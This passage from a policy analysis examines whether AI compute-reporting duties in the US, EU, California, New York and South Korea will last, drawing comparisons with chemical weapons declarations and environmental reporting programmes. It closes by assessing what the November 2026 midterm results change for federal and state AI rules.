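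The American part of the system started late. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998, and the Commerce Department took until the end of 1999 to write the rules. American companies began filing in 2000, and inspections of their plants started that year. Every president since Bill Clinton has kept this reporting system. The bureau that runs it, now called BIS, also sent out the 2024 AI survey.

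The Chemical Weapons Convention included both declarations and inspections from the start, and companies knew when they first filed that an inspector might follow, so it isn't an example of reporting that grew into inspection. Its more useful lesson is that declarations last when someone else depends on them. If the United States stopped filing, it would break the treaty, and the inspectors and other governments would soon notice. Chemical companies also have a reason to support the system, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The treaty has not solved the problem of hidden sites, however. A member state can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

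Four cases can't prove a theory, especially when two are still changing, but they suggest that the first question should cover exemptions as well as repeal. They also suggest that outside users matter more than the number of companies that file, since the ownership register covered far more companies than the toxics inventory but was missed by far fewer people.

### How the AI duties compare

The table applies the same six questions to the main AI measures. The entries are judgements, and several could change within a year.

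| Measure | Legal rank | Funded office | Users outside the office | Sunk costs | Second jurisdiction | Cross-party purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reports under the 2023 order | Executive order | BIS, with its survey staff | None known | One survey | Not yet in force elsewhere | No |
| EU notification | EU legislation, but the Commission can change the threshold | AI Office, short of staff | Few until the Commission publishes its list | Compute records | Partly, South Korea | Broad, with disputes over the threshold |
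| California's SB 53 | State statute | An emergency office with many other duties | Readers of the public safety documents | Safety frameworks and incident procedures | New York and Illinois | Partly |
| New York's registry | State statute | Yes, paid for by developers | Readers of the public list | Low so far | None for registration | Partly |
| South Korea's safety filing | Statute, with a grace period | Ministry | None known | Low so far | Partly, the EU | Yes, it survived a change of president |
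| November 2026 export rule | Agency rule, partly open to legal challenge | BIS licensing staff | Congress and suppliers | Customer checks, growing | No close equivalent | Yes, on restricting China |
| US voluntary testing and incident requests of 2026 | Executive order and official statements | Several agencies | Congress | Low | State incident laws | Partly |

The measures are weakest in the users column because no authority publishes a developer's compute figure under any of them. If the filings stopped, few people would know what they had lost. The Commission could publish its overdue list of models, which would give researchers and other companies information they would notice losing.

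Past spending on compliance also probably protects a reporting duty less than it appears to. Developers would count chip-hours even without a law, so they have no reason to defend the duty just because they already keep those records. But an operator of foreign data centres that has paid to trace who owns its customers may want its competitors to bear the same cost.

### Did the American duties lapse or come back?

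The American experience is strong evidence against relying on executive orders for compute reporting, but it provides little evidence about how long a statute with a working office would last. The 2023 order is no longer in force, BIS never finished the two reporting rules it proposed in 2024, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. All of these measures came from the executive branch, and none operated long enough to give companies much to defend.

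The other reading is that the policy survived elsewhere. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in state law and customer checks in export control. Whether these rules came from the earlier policy or resemble it by coincidence depends on what can be shown to have carried over.

The wording of the 2023 order's compute threshold survived in state law. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and California's SB 53 uses the same number and phrase. The duties attached to the threshold have a different source. Ziosi and her co-authors trace SB 53's "trust but verify" approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The state laws therefore kept the order's way of choosing companies but dropped its questions about clusters and planned training runs.

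The export rule has a separate origin. According to National Law Review, BIS traces its ban on remote access to an October 2023 rule that restricted exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS announced that earlier rule about two weeks before Biden signed the AI order. Export rules also already had their own know-your-customer guidance, and in the new rule BIS tells data centres to follow it.

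The Republican administration that ended Biden's AI reports seems to have kept and extended some of his chip export rules. In January 2025, a few days before Biden left office, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which concerned companies that make and package chips. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule tightens existing controls on the same kinds of company. Those are probably the January 2025 controls.

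There is less sign of continuity in staff. According to WilmerHale, BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the export rule when it announced it. BIS employees will process the licences, but no public account connects the rule to the people who drafted the 2024 proposals. The US AI Safety Institute is a better example of an office that survived. It now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). But it works on model testing and standards, so its survival didn't preserve any compute records.

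No data is known to have been transferred either. The answers to the 2024 survey were confidential, and neither California nor New York appears to have received them. Companies may have reused their survey calculations when they later worked out whether European or state law covered them. That would have been sensible, but no company has publicly said it did this.

Without Biden's order, California might well have chosen a different compute threshold or based the threshold on training cost. BIS would probably have written much the same export rule, because Chinese companies would still have been renting chips in Malaysia. So the second reading is right about the threshold but mostly wrong about the customer checks.

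### When the duty lasts longer than the measure

A reporting duty can also last too long without being updated. In 2035, companies may still be reporting training compute even if most of a model's abilities by then come from computing that the law doesn't count. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar problem. Its list of the most dangerous chemicals did not name the Novichok nerve agents until November 2019, more than a year after one was used in an attack in the English city of Salisbury. Adding them was the first change member states had made to the treaty's lists.

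**Review clauses** weaken a reporting duty's durability the least. The law requires an office to review the measure by a set date, but the duty continues even if the office is late. California's SB 53, for example, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. However, nobody has to act on the recommendations. Each review also gives companies a scheduled opportunity to lobby for a narrower definition, while the people who benefit from the records are unlikely to take part.

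**Adjustable thresholds** let officials correct the measure faster, but they also let officials weaken the duty. An official who may set any threshold could raise it from 10^26 to 10^30 operations and leave a law in force that covers nobody. Officials used a similar power to remove American filers from the ownership register. The law behind the toxics inventory limits this power by letting the EPA change a chemical's reporting threshold only if plants above the new threshold still account for a substantial majority of the releases covered by the law. An AI law could let officials move the compute threshold as long as the filings still covered, say, 80 percent of the computing used for large training runs. The office would need an independent estimate of the total, which is one more reason to collect chip and electricity records.

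State greenhouse gas programmes face the same choice when they borrow federal definitions. At least nine use parts of the federal rule. New Jersey refers to some of the federal measurement methods without naming a version, so its rules follow every federal update but could become useless if the EPA repeals the original. California names the dates of the federal provisions it borrows, so its programme is safe from a federal repeal, but the state has to update the provisions itself. A state AI law that defined a covered model "as in federal law" would run the same risk as New Jersey's rules.

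Expiry dates guarantee that legislators look at a law again, but they also carry the greatest risk of a lapse. Suppose a duty needs renewal every two years and each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing on time. The duty needs four renewals to last ten years without a break, and the chance that all four pass on time is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. A duty with a ten-year term needs no renewals to last that long. Even the Defense Production Act, which had been renewed many times, lapsed in 2025.

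Patashnik suggests giving short terms to programmes whose beneficiaries will fight for renewal, such as dental benefits for pensioners, and making programmes with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible, with a term of at least a decade. Compute reporting is clearly the second kind. Legislators who want the measure reviewed could put an expiry date on the threshold rather than on the duty to report. If officials hadn't confirmed or replaced the threshold after three years, a default formula would take over, perhaps a tenth of the largest known training run. Companies would be less certain about who must file, but they would have to keep their reporting systems.

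### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December they held at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will control committees, hearings and subpoenas from January, but they will lack the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto (290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes). President Trump stays in office until January 2029.

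Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the midterm elections rescind none of the administration's AI measures. The order directing challenges to state AI laws and the order creating the voluntary framework for frontier developers remain in force. The export rule also stays unless the administration or a court changes it. The elections have no direct effect on the duties in the EU or South Korea.

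State AI laws are safer from federal preemption than they were. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) considers congressional preemption far less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum. Preemption had already failed twice under a Republican Congress. The first time, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (Butler, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, 2025). The second attempt, in the defence bill that December, failed against opposition that ran from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. This suggests that state rules have some protection from both parties, at least until Congress offers a serious federal standard.

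More states may now adopt such rules, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six, and took full control of government in six more states. If several of these states copy New York's registry, developers will have to report the same details to more than one authority. But if only Democratic states copy it, registration may come to look partisan, and a later Republican Congress would have more reason to preempt it.

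The FRONTIER Act, one of the federal drafts, faces a similar problem. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to preempt only weaker state laws and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The new version would probably produce better records, but a bill without Republican support has little chance of becoming law before 2029. If it passed with only one party's votes, the evidence Patashnik cites suggests it would also be easier to repeal.

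Chip controls have the broadest support. The House committee that handled the Remote Access Security Act approved it 51 to 0, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would go further and permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Support for keeping chips from China doesn't necessarily extend to recording what American developers do with theirs. Washington finds it easiest to keep the rules aimed at foreigners, as it did with the ownership register after 2025.

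The new Congress will have more influence through spending. It could pay for staff at an office that collects compute records, or attach a reporting requirement to a bill that the president needs to sign. Greenhouse gas reporting began this way in 2007, when a Democratic Congress included it in a spending act that a Republican president signed. That requirement left the thresholds to the EPA, which is partly why a later EPA could propose ending most of the programme. A compute provision passed this way would need to specify which sites and training runs an agency may never exempt.

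From January, a committee could also start with a simpler step and ask the Commerce Department what it learned from the 2024 survey, who holds the answers and whether anyone plans to delete them. Committees have already shown interest in AI filings, since House Democratic leaders asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.
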